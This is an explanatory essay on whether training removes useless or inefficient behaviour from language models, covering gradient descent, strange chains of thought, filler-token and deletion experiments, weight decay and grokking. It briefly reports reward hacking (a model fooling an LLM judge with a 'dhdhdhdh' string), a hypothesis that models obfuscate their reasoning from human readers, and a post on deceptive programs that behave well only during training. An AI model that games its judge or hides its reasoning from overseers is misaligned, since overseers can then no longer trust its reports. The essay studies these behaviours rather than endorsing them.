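# Whether training removes useless or inefficient behaviours from AI systems

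## The argument that training removes useless behaviour

Developers train an AI system to meet an objective, which is a number to lower or raise, such as the error in its predictions or the share of problems it solves. An automatic procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the system in whatever direction improves that number. Many people infer that this should remove behaviours that serve no purpose, so that a system with enough training has few left. If this is right, anyone trying to understand a trained system from outside can assume that whatever it still does is there for a reason.

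There is reason to doubt that training removes useless behaviour, because extensively trained models still show it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, lists irrelevant, unproductive and repetitive reasoning among the failures of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer.

Suppose a language model learns to solve arithmetic problems and writes "Numbers reward patience" after each correct answer. The sentence cannot have helped the model produce the answer, because it comes afterwards, and no user asked for it. Whether more training removes the sentence depends on the kind of training.

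### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. They start at random values, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, and training then adjusts them automatically. A behaviour is a regular pattern in what the finished system outputs or does, as distinct from the weights that produce it.

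Training needs a score. A loss is a score to lower, usually a measure of error, and a reward is a score to raise. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight alone went up a little. This rate of change is the weight's slope, and the full list of slopes is the gradient. The procedure then moves each weight a small distance against its slope:

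new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Plain gradient descent has no rule for deleting anything that goes unused. It lowers a weight if a slightly larger value would increase the loss, but if the weight makes no difference to the loss, the slope is zero and the weight stays the same.

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In the first, pre-training, the model works through text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", after which the model should assign its highest probability, out of some 32,000 tokens, to "jumps". If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is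 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the pre-training objective as the sum of log p over a text, averaged over all the training texts. Since log p is the loss with its sign reversed, maximising this objective is the same as minimising the average loss per text.

The result is a base model, which continues text, and its continuations can look pointless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The output names George W. Bush, then continues with three other politicians, an executive order, a stray "search:" and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. The extra text is useless to someone who wants an answer, but it is quite a reasonable prediction of what web pages contain, and pre-training didn't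 train the model to leave it out.

The next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good answers and train the model to predict them. The loss is the same as before, and only the text is different. This stage discourages the sentence about patience if the examples leave it out. Suppose the examples stop after the answer, but the model gives 90 per cent probability to continuing with "Numbers". At most 10 per cent remains for stopping, so the loss at that point is at least 2.30, and training lowers it by moving probability from the sentence to the stop. If the examples contain the sentence, the same process trains the model to write it.

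The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the update makes the contents of high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check of the answer, as in mathematics and code. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described RL with automatic checks as the major new training stage of 2025, in a year-end review quoted by Simon Willison (2025). RL scores the model's output as a whole, whereas imitation trains the model towards a specific text, token by token. A check of only the final number therefore gives the same reward whether or not the output includes the sentence about patience.

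### The elimination argument

Written out in full, the inference from training to leanness has five premises:

1. The behaviour has a cost.
2. The objective counts that cost.
3. The behaviour and some alternative to it both occur in training.
4. The update can attribute the cost to the behaviour.
5. When all of that is so, small steps lead to a version of the system without the behaviour, and training lasts long enough to take them.

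Therefore the behaviour disappears.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all five premises must accept the conclusion. But training by itself doesn't guarantee any of them. If any premise is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect the behaviour to disappear, though a change that training makes for an unrelated reason could still remove it by accident.

Writers often compare gradient descent to natural selection, which probably gives the argument some of its appeal. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) objected that natural selection also shapes the architecture and the learning rule, whereas engineers choose both in machine learning.

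Some useless behaviours do no harm, so practice does not remove them. A cook who taps the spoon twice on the rim of the pot while the water heats loses nothing by it, and years of cooking will not stop the tapping. Such harmless behaviours are probably rare in language models, because every extra token takes computing time. More often, the behaviour wastes something that the training objective leaves out. An office worker who prints every email wastes the firm's paper, but a bonus based only on sales gives her no reason to stop. Similarly, when an automatic check determines the reward, the sentence about patience uses computing that the developer pays for and takes the user time to read, but neither affects the reward.

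The blog post *Deception?* examines this condition for wasted computation in general. It considers programs that look good during training so that they can pursue other aims later. Such programs spend computation on plans that do nothing for the task, and the post argues that this counts against them if the training process has a speed prior, meaning a tendency to select programs that compute less. The effect also depends on how the preference measures computation. A preference for a low maximum lets a program waste computation on easy tasks as long as it stays under the limit, while a preference for a low average penalises waste on all tasks.

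The training objective can even reward inefficiency. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions length bias, a tilt towards longer answers, among the difficulties of training on human preferences. Where longer answers score better, padding earns reward, so the argument gives no reason to expect training to remove it.

Even if the objective penalises a useless behaviour, training needs an alternative to compare it with. Imitation largely avoids this problem because the examples supply the alternative, but in RL the model has to produce it by chance. If the model writes the sentence about patience 999 times in 1,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all 100 attempts in a batch will include it. A reward that penalised the sentence would then lower every score in the batch equally, so the differences between scores would not reveal the sentence as the cause.

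Even when a model tries alternatives, training can fail to identify which behaviours helped. RL on a final score rewards each attempt as a whole, a problem Karpathy described in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A model attempts a mathematics problem many times, and a few attempts reach the right answer. The update then makes every token in those attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gives the same account of the update and uses Caleb Biddulph's term "vestigial reasoning" for written steps that may survive in this way without contributing to the reasoning.

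The defect Karpathy describes adds noise to training, and this noise should in principle average out over many attempts. Wrong turns also occur in failed attempts, where the update makes them less likely, so with enough attempts training should discourage a habit that lowers the score. The problem is worse when there are few attempts, or when the habit nearly always accompanies success, as the sentence about patience does.

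Scoring each step separately would supply the missing information, but Karpathy sees no obvious way to automate this. Developers can use a language model as the judge, but the model in training will almost certainly find text that the judge wrongly scores highly. He recalled a case in which the reward on mathematics problems suddenly jumped to perfect. Training had taught the model to begin its solutions sensibly and then trail off into "dhdhdhdh", a useless string that the judge happened to score as correct.

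The remaining question is whether training can get from the present system to a leaner one. Two-finger typists who switch to touch-typing usually get slower before they get faster, so a typist who accepts only changes that help at once will never switch. Gradient descent is restricted in much the same way. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning describes it as "greedy and local", liable to get stuck and not guaranteed to find the best solution, though the chapter adds that it works remarkably well in practice. It can get stuck when a useless behaviour shares weights with a useful one, so that every small change that weakens the first also damages the second. Even when training could remove a useless behaviour, it may end too soon. Updates do little to change a behaviour that seldom affects the score, and developers stop training when the scores are good enough or the budget runs out,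 even if useless behaviours remain.

### Three claims of different strength

People who rely on the elimination argument often slide between three claims, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that training removes behaviour that worsens the score. This is the version that the five premises support, and it is hard to dispute as a statement of tendency, because updates are designed to lower the loss or raise the reward. Such behaviour can still survive if the model has no better alternative, if training doesn't trace the worse score to the behaviour, if the updates can't reach the better alternative from where the model is, or if training ends too soon.

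A stronger claim is that training removes behaviour that has no effect on the score. The objective doesn't support this, because it gives the update no signal against such behaviour. Something else would have to remove it, which could be a penalty added by the developers, weight decay (a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the data push it back), or chance. The sentence about patience lowers the score during imitation of clean examples but has no effect on it during RL with an automatic check, so the same habit can fall under either claim depending on the stage.

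The boldest claim is that training finds the most economical solution. That would mean no other system that scores as well is more economical than the finished one, which is far more than a local procedure can guarantee. The claim is also unclear unless "economical" is defined, and *Deception?* separates two meanings, simplicity and speed. The post reports evidence that standard training favours the simplest functions that fit the data, whereas developers would have to add a preference for fast programs. A fast program may not be simple. For example, a table of all 8,100 products of two-digit numbers gives any answer in a single lookup but takes pages to write down, while the method children learn at school fits in a few lines but takes several steps to carry out. The post warns that an excessive preference for speed might select something like a lookup table, which fails on inputs outside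 the training data.

Work on small networks shows that a network can fit its task well and still be far from economical. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) examines how gradient descent adapts the capacity of networks with a single hidden layer, to explain why engineers can often reduce a network's capacity after training. The trained network in effect uses only as much capacity as the task requires, but the surplus remains until someone removes it in a separate step, so training alone has not produced the most economical network.

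People make the same mistake when they read a model's chain of thought and assume that each line contributes to the answer. Rewarding correct answers gives reason to expect only that lines leading to wrong answers will become rarer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, doubts that RL gives models an incentive to write faithful reasoning. Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss useful text as useless. The same article describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.

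## How to tell whether a behaviour serves a purpose

To find out whether training removes useless behaviour, researchers need a definition of "useless" and an experiment that can detect it.

### Kinds of useless behaviour

Whether a behaviour is useless depends on the objective. It is harmful if the model would score better without it, and neutral if the score would stay the same. The sentence about patience can be either, depending on the stage of training. Some behaviours that look wasteful improve the score. For example, a model that writes out every carry in a long addition uses extra tokens, but it may get more sums right.

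These terms describe a behaviour's current effect, not how it arose. A behaviour is vestigial if it once helped, or once accompanied success, and persists though it no longer helps. Early in training, a model might count the days between two dates by listing them. If it later learns to subtract but still writes the list, the list is vestigial. A by-product, or spandrel, exists only because it comes with something else that helps. A model that learns algebra from textbooks may also pick up the phrase "it is easy to see that". The finished model contains no record of how a behaviour arose, so researchers can tell the two kinds apart only if they saved earlier versions and can look for a time when the behaviour helped.

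A behaviour may also be useful in a way nobody has noticed. Observers will assume it has no effect on performance until someone removes it and the system's score falls.

### Two measures of usefulness

There are two ways to remove a behaviour, and they can give different answers. Researchers can block it in the present model and leave the weights alone:

deletion cost = present model's score − its score with the behaviour blocked

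Or they can go back and train a model that never acquires it:

retraining cost = present model's score − score of a model trained without the behaviour

Suppose a model restates each question in capital letters before solving it, and solves 80 of 100 problems. When researchers block the restatement and change nothing else, it solves only 65. This drop doesn't show that capital letters help with mathematics, because every solution in training came after a restatement, so the model has had no practice solving problems without one. The researchers then train a second model from the same starting point for equally long, with a penalty that stops it from picking up the habit. It also solves 80, so the first model needs the habit, but a retrained model can do without it.

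Such a habit is hard for training to remove, for the same reason that the two-finger typist never switches. The model succeeds less often when it skips the restatement, so reinforcement learning teaches it to skip less, even though a model that had never learned the habit would do just as well.

The measures can also differ in the other direction. A pianist can skip her scales on the day of a concert and play just as well, but she would play worse if she had never practised them. Similarly, a model may no longer need a behaviour that helped it learn.

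Deletion takes only an edit and a rerun, whereas retraining takes a lot of compute and its result varies from run to run. Most of the available evidence therefore concerns deletion.

### Strange chains of thought

After long reinforcement learning with automatic checks, some models write chains of thought that barely resemble human language. One transcript contains the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". It is hard to see what these words could contribute, but that is only weak evidence that they contribute nothing.

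*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2025), collects six possible explanations for why models' chains of thought can be strange. More than one may be true at once.

| Hypothesis | Where the odd text comes from | Effect of deleting it | Another prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, better language | The model has found a more compact or efficient way to reason | Performance falls a great deal | Word frequencies follow the same statistical law as in human languages |
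| Spandrels | Successful attempts happened to contain it, so training reinforced it along with the good reasoning | Performance falls slightly or not at all | Other tokens hardly depend on it |
| Context refresh | Filler puts distance between the model and a line of reasoning that was going nowhere | Performance falls somewhat | It comes in large blocks, and less often from models that can use tools |
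| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from human readers | None stated | It is more common when a human is likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | The model's language wanders at random without improving | None stated | A penalty on odd language during training costs nothing |
| Conflicting shards | Two learned procedures interfere with each other | None stated | It appears on unusual questions and does not grow much during training |

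1a3orn illustrates the spandrel hypothesis with an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and wears them to important games from then on. The socks accompanied the wins but didn't cause them, so they are also vestigial in the sense defined above. In context refresh, by contrast, the text helps even though it contains no reasoning, much as a walk can help someone who is stuck on a problem.

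Deletion can test only three of the six hypotheses, and it doesn't distinguish well between two of those, spandrels and context refresh. A loss of two points, for example, would fit either. The type of behaviour can also change during training. 1a3orn suggests that odd tokens might begin as spandrels, survive because they happen to refresh the context, and then become part of the reasoning.

Other evidence can help test hypotheses that deletion cannot. On science puzzles, OpenAI's model o3 used the word "marinade" 8,344 times as often as it appears in ordinary human text. On puzzles about AI alignment, where a model would have more reason to expect a human reader, o3 used it 6,943 times as often. A model trying to hide its reasoning would probably use the word more when it expected a reader, so this counts against deliberate obfuscation, at least for that word.

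If natural drift were the whole explanation, training the behaviour away should not lower performance. A little evidence on this comes from the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which Arun Jose quoted in a comment on the post. DeepSeek had added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, and performance fell. 1a3orn therefore doubts that drift explains everything. However, the loss was small, and mixing two languages is much milder than writing gibberish.

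### Cutting out the illegible text

Jose also measured the effect of deletion. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports tests of 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Ten were reasoning models: R1, its sibling R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four were non-reasoning models, included for comparison.

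Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible chains of thought, but then wrote the answer in readable text. One of R1's chains, on a question about bromobenzene, included the words "Sibelius" and "Mom likes". DeepSeek-V3, the base model behind R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote like this, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause. Chains became less legible towards the end. They were also less legible on harder questions, even after Jose allowed for the longer chains those questions produced.

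To test whether the illegible text mattered, Jose took chains that QwQ had written, cut each one where it became illegible, and had QwQ answer from the legible part alone. QwQ gave 36 per cent more incorrect answers. The paper's abstract gives this as a 53 per cent fall in accuracy. The two figures are compatible if QwQ originally answered about 40 questions in 100 correctly. Wrong answers would then rise from 60 to about 82, and right answers fall from 40 to about 18.

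Jose also had QwQ answer every question 100 times, and checked whether its more legible attempts were more often correct. The correlation (r) between legibility and correctness was positive for some questions and negative for others. It averaged 0.061, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Illegible reasoning was therefore about as successful as legible reasoning.

This result is compatible with the large loss from cutting, because the two experiments measure different things. QwQ may do equally well with legible and illegible chains and still depend on the rest of a chain it has begun. Similarly, a commuter may have two equally fast roads to work, so her choice between them doesn't affect whether she arrives on time, but she will be late if someone closes her chosen road when she is halfway along it.

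The correlation also makes it plausible that a model could learn to reason legibly without losing much performance, though we would have to retrain a model to confirm this. Jose reaches a similar conclusion and notes that Claude models perform very well with readable reasoning. This is suggestive at best, because Claude models differ from the others in many other ways.

Jose thinks the odd tokens are probably vestigial in the unusual sense that they may carry no reasoning themselves but still give the network more rounds of computation in which useful reasoning happens. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, Jose expected that removing them entirely would make performance worse, "though not much worse".

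The cutting experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because along with the odd words it removed any legible reasoning that came later, and it forced QwQ to answer before it would normally have finished. Cutting legible chains at the same points would show how much of the loss comes from stopping early.

### When removal itself does the damage

A more general objection is that models rarely or never have part of their text missing during training. A model may therefore do badly because the situation is unfamiliar, even if the missing text served no purpose. Jose acknowledged in the same comments that this effect is hard to distinguish from a real loss of function.

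A chess experiment shows that the method of removing a behaviour can greatly affect the result. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model to choose moves after several silent steps. In each step, the model feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, back into itself instead of writing a word. After reinforcement learning, 61 per cent of its moves were legal. Replacing the contents of the silent steps with random noise of similar size, or with one fixed list of numbers, made no detectable difference. Removing the steps altogether slightly worsened the results, while filling them with zeros reduced legal moves to 9 per cent.

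The model probably did not rely heavily on its silent reasoning, since noise did less damage than zeros even though it destroys the content just as thoroughly. The zeros probably did so much damage because the model had never received such an input. A researcher who had tried only zeros might have concluded that the model relied heavily on this reasoning. One independent researcher studied a single model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems, but the same problem applies to any test that works by deleting something.

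Comparing several kinds of edit gives better evidence than any one of them. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, use three. They tell the model not to reason, they have another model reword its reasoning, or they replace the reasoning with an equally long passage about an unrelated task. After each edit they measure the probability p that the model still gives to its original answer. With the loss again equal to −log p, their score for the edit that forbids reasoning is:

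(loss after the edit − original loss) ÷ (loss after the edit + original loss)

If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30 and the score is 0.91. If p stays the same, the score is 0.

If a chain of thought works through its ordinary meaning, rewording it should not make the model's answers worse, but forbidding it or replacing it with an irrelevant passage should. If the chain contains a private code, rewording should also make the answers worse. If the model needs only the extra tokens, an irrelevant passage should work as well as the original. If the model could answer without any reasoning, forbidding the chain should change little. So rewording a new language of the kind 1a3orn describes should make the answers worse, while replacing text that merely refreshes the context with other filler should not.

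To check the method, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a small model to have each defect. The tests mostly identified the right defect, though the signal from rewording weakened as training continued. Liu and colleagues concede that forbidding or replacing the reasoning may disturb some models more than others, so the method reduces the problem of unfamiliar input but doesn't remove it.

According to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text and found no drop in performance on a formal reasoning task.

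### Filler that helps

Text with no meaning can still help a language model. The model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation at each token. Each extra token allows more computation, and later tokens can use the results.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed this in a small model. The model received a list of numbers and had to decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. The answer for 05, 75, 22 and 13 is yes, because the digits of the last three add up to 10 in both positions. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy with a row of dots between the list and the answer, but failed without the dots, even after five times as many training steps.

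The dots can help here because the work divides into independent parts. At each dot, the model can add one pair of numbers and, in a later layer, look for a third number that completes the sum. Dots cannot replace written steps when each step needs the result of the one before.

The small model learned to use the dots only when its training also included examples that spelled out the pair-by-pair method. The commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better with filler than without it.

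Some more recent models benefit without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler (dots, counting sequences or the alphabet) between a question and its answer. On systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. But Qwen 3 480B improved only from 43 to 47 per cent on a letter puzzle and not at all on addition. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had not yet received the question.

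Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the models used the work done at the dots. For one kind of question, the model had to add a number to a fact, such as 93 to Mozart's age at death. They ran two questions with different facts but the same number to add, then copied the model's internal state at the dots from one run into the other. With 100 dots, the model answered the question the state was copied from 13 per cent of the time. The dots were identical in both runs, so those answers must have come from what the model had computed there.

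In these experiments the filler was the researchers' idea. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, could write the filler itself when they gave it examples and told it not to reason in words. When it wrote 25 dots, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 to 39.2 per cent. This shows that a model can benefit from filler it has written, but it does not show that ordinary training teaches models to write filler for that purpose.

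The purpose of some behaviours is unknown. A reader of 1a3orn's post pointed out that the evaluation organisation METR had found long runs of dots in GPT-5's chain of thought, nearly all in blocks of exactly 16. The dots could be a meaningless habit or could give the model room to compute, and we can't tell which from their appearance. It would be more informative to delete them, then replace them with other filler, and see whether the model's performance changes.

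### Reasoning that changes nothing

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that much of the text in chains of thought isn't useful and that "you can actually take it out."

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test individual reasoning steps by slightly changing the numbers in a step and measuring how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes.

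The second test matters because reasoning often contains backups. Suppose a model calculates a result and then checks it. If the calculation is intact, spoiling the check lowers the model's confidence only from 0.95 to 0.94. If the calculation is already spoiled, spoiling the check lowers confidence from 0.60 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.205. A test that removes one step at a time would find only the first drop and make the check look useless, because the check matters mainly when the calculation goes wrong.

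Even by this more generous test, many steps do almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. In a 2026 revision that covers newer models, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on a standard set of mathematics problems were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, which a reader would expect to matter most.

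A low score shows that the model ignores the numbers in a step, but the model may still use the step's tokens as filler. Removing whole steps tests this better. Zhao and colleagues found that Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy after they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy.

The paper also reports retraining a smaller Nemotron model on 300 chains of thought with half the steps removed. The model's accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed at 88 per cent, while its average chain shrank from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper calls this a 66 per cent reduction, but its own figures give one third. For this model, much of the removed text could be trained away, as well as deleted, with little loss of accuracy.

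Some researchers doubt that such findings apply to the best current systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that earlier Apple results critical of AI reasoning came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. This objection applies less to the results of Zhao and colleagues, which include models from 2026. But those models have open weights, and outsiders cannot run the same test on reasoning models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic because these companies do not publish the models' raw chains of thought.

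A behaviour that is of little use in a finished model may still have been useful in training. One example is reflection, in which a model re-examines an answer it has already reached. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. More than 90 per cent of the reflections confirmed the model's existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

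Stopping a model at its first answer shows how much the reflection after that answer improves accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, this saved 30 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent. The loss shrank from 3.8 to 2.9 points when a second model predicted which problems needed more reflection and Qwen3-8B continued on those.

To see what reflection contributes to learning, Kang and colleagues trained two small models on several sets of worked solutions. The solutions in each set stopped at a different point, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth. Every set contained the same number of tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer problems. Even so, the models that learned from the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those that learned from the least. Training on reflection helped mainly by improving the models' first answers, which accounted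 for 3.75 points of the gain. The reflection that followed those answers added only 0.3.

The extra reflections did not teach the models to correct mistakes. When Kang and colleagues varied the share of solutions with a successful correction from none to all, accuracy changed by less than 2 points and the models became no better at fixing wrong answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections help because they show the model several ways to solve the same problem.

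## What happens to unused parts inside a network

Deleting a behaviour shows whether a finished model needs it. A related question is whether training removes groups of weights that contribute nothing to the model's score.

Training data alone do not remove unused parts of a network, because a weight that makes no difference to the loss keeps its value, often the random one it started with. The same can happen to a whole neuron. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its input is negative on every training example, the slope of the loss with respect to each of its weights is zero, so the data neither remove the neuron nor bring it back into use.

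### Weight decay

Unused weights therefore shrink only if something other than the data acts on them. The usual candidate is weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w

Here η is the learning rate, which is the step size in the update rule, and λ sets the strength of the decay. The update also applies the correction from the data, but for an unused weight that correction is zero. After n steps, the fraction of the weight that remains is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the half-life:

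n = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − ηλ) ≈ ln 2 ÷ (ηλ)

The approximation works because −ln(1 − x) is almost equal to x when x is small. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the half-life is about 23,000 steps, and the weight takes about 154,000 steps to shrink to 1 per cent of its original size. Decay shrinks an unused weight gradually, somewhat as mutations gradually disable a gene that an organism no longer needs.

In practice, weight decay often has a weaker effect because developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. Over 100,000 steps at a constant rate of 0.0003, an unused weight shrinks to 5 per cent of its original size. If the rate instead falls steadily to zero over the same period, the weight shrinks to 22 per cent. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning typically use much lower rates than pre-training. At a rate of 0.000001, the half-life would be about 7 million steps, so unused weights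 left over from pre-training would barely shrink.

Normalisation layers, which most language models contain, weaken the effect in a different way. They rescale incoming signals to a standard overall size, so if decay halves all the weights that feed one of these layers, the layer's output stays the same. Decay then matters only where it shrinks some weights relative to others.

Useful weights shrink too, but the data push back. Suppose the loss is lowest at w = 1 and its slope is b(w − 1), where b measures how much the weight matters. The weight settles where the pull of the data balances the decay, b(1 − w) = λw, which gives:

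w = b ÷ (b + λ)

With λ = 0.1, a weight with b = 0.9 settles at 0.9, one with b = 0.1 settles at 0.5, and a useless weight, with b = 0, shrinks towards zero. So decay also shrinks weights that help only a little, and a skill that the data stop exercising can fade because nothing counteracts the decay.

Setting an unused circuit's weights to zero does not make an ordinary network faster to run. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others carries out a million multiplications for every token, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Useless text does add computing time, because every extra token takes another pass through the network. A developer who penalised a model for computing time would therefore put pressure on its useless text but not on its unused circuits.

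### A memorised solution disappears

Grokking is the clearest known case of training removing something from a network. The network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Long after it has learned to get every training example right, it begins to get new ones right.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside the network during this time. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

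By then the network no longer relied on memory. It places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One value of k is not enough to tell the answers apart. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998, but with k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.99. The network adds up the waves for five values of k, and the correct answer then stands out clearly.

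Because Nanda and colleagues knew the circle method, they could track it separately from the memorised solution. Removing the five waves from the outputs forced the network to rely on memory, and removing everything else forced it to rely on the circle method. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. The circuit for the circle method formed between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, although loss on training pairs and new pairs hardly changed. The memorised solution then faded between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, and performance on new pairs suddenly improved only during this cleanup.

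Both solutions gave correct answers on the training pairs, so the training data put little pressure on the network to drop either one. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, at which decay alone halves a weight every 693 steps. Each pass through the training data was a single step, so the cleanup lasted about 4,600 steps, long enough for decay alone to shrink a weight to 1 per cent of its original size. With less decay the networks took much longer to grok, and without decay or some similar pressure towards smaller weights they never did.

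The cleanup was also incomplete. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the five waves from the finished network's outputs, its loss fell by 70 per cent, so the remnants were slightly harmful. But the loss was already only about 0.00000024, so a training update could reduce it very little by correcting the error. The first layer also still encoded a sixth wave that the later layers hardly used.

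### Why decay removes one circuit and keeps another

Weight decay acts on the weights of both circuits, so it is not obvious why the memorising one should lose. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it needs smaller weights to produce an equally confident answer. They write the objective as:

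total loss = prediction loss + (α ÷ 2) × sum of squared weights

The slope of the added term is αw, so under plain gradient descent it shrinks weights as the decay rule does. Once both circuits fit the training data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient, general circuit and weakening the other. On this account, grokking takes a long time because a network learns the general circuit more slowly than the other one.

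Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples, whereas a general circuit already covers the new examples. Memorising should therefore be more efficient with very few examples, and the general circuit should become more efficient above some critical dataset size. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on pairs with random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so many correct pairs that their answers came almost entirely from the circle method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but the others did not.

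The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported before, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. If researchers keep training a grokked network on a small enough part of the same data, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again, and the network should return to it. In their experiments, accuracy on new pairs fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero when the amount of data was below a threshold. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.

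Ungrokking matters for the elimination argument because training dropped the more useful of the two circuits, by ordinary standards. This general circuit worked on every pair, including all those in the smaller dataset. But the objective measured only performance on that dataset and the size of the weights, and by that measure the general circuit was less efficient.

Training can also end with both circuits in place. Varma and colleagues assume in a simplified model that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c to the power κ. An output of size u then adds a penalty proportional to u^(2/κ). Suppose that the memorising circuit's penalty is four times the general circuit's for the same output, and that their outputs, m and g, must add up to 1. If κ is 1, the penalty g² + 4m² is smallest when g is 0.8 and m is 0.2, so the less efficient memorising circuit still produces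 a fifth of the output. If κ is 4, the penalty √g + 4√m is smallest when the general circuit produces all of it. In simple networks κ is the number of layers, which suggests that training removes inefficient circuits more thoroughly from deeper networks, though real circuits may not follow this rule.

Experiments also produced such mixtures. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on slightly more data than their estimate of the critical size, and at least six clearly succeeded only partially on new pairs. One settled at 83 per cent accuracy.

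Varma and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this account. Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, though it is slower, so something else must sometimes favour the general circuit. Varma and colleagues also expect large models to contain many circuits of varying efficiency rather than two distinct groups, in which case there might be no sudden cleanup.

The theory explains why the general circuit takes over once it exists, but not why training builds it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this with a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which favourable random starting values decide which waves a network ends up with. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier work had not fully explained why gradient descent produces waves at all from this kind of data. This gap matters because decay cannot replace a wasteful circuit until training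 has produced a better one.

### How many neurons remain in use

Even when networks learn the same method, they can differ greatly in how many neurons they leave idle. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 and counted the neurons that took part. If aⱼ is the strength of neuron j's outgoing connections, the effective number of neurons is:

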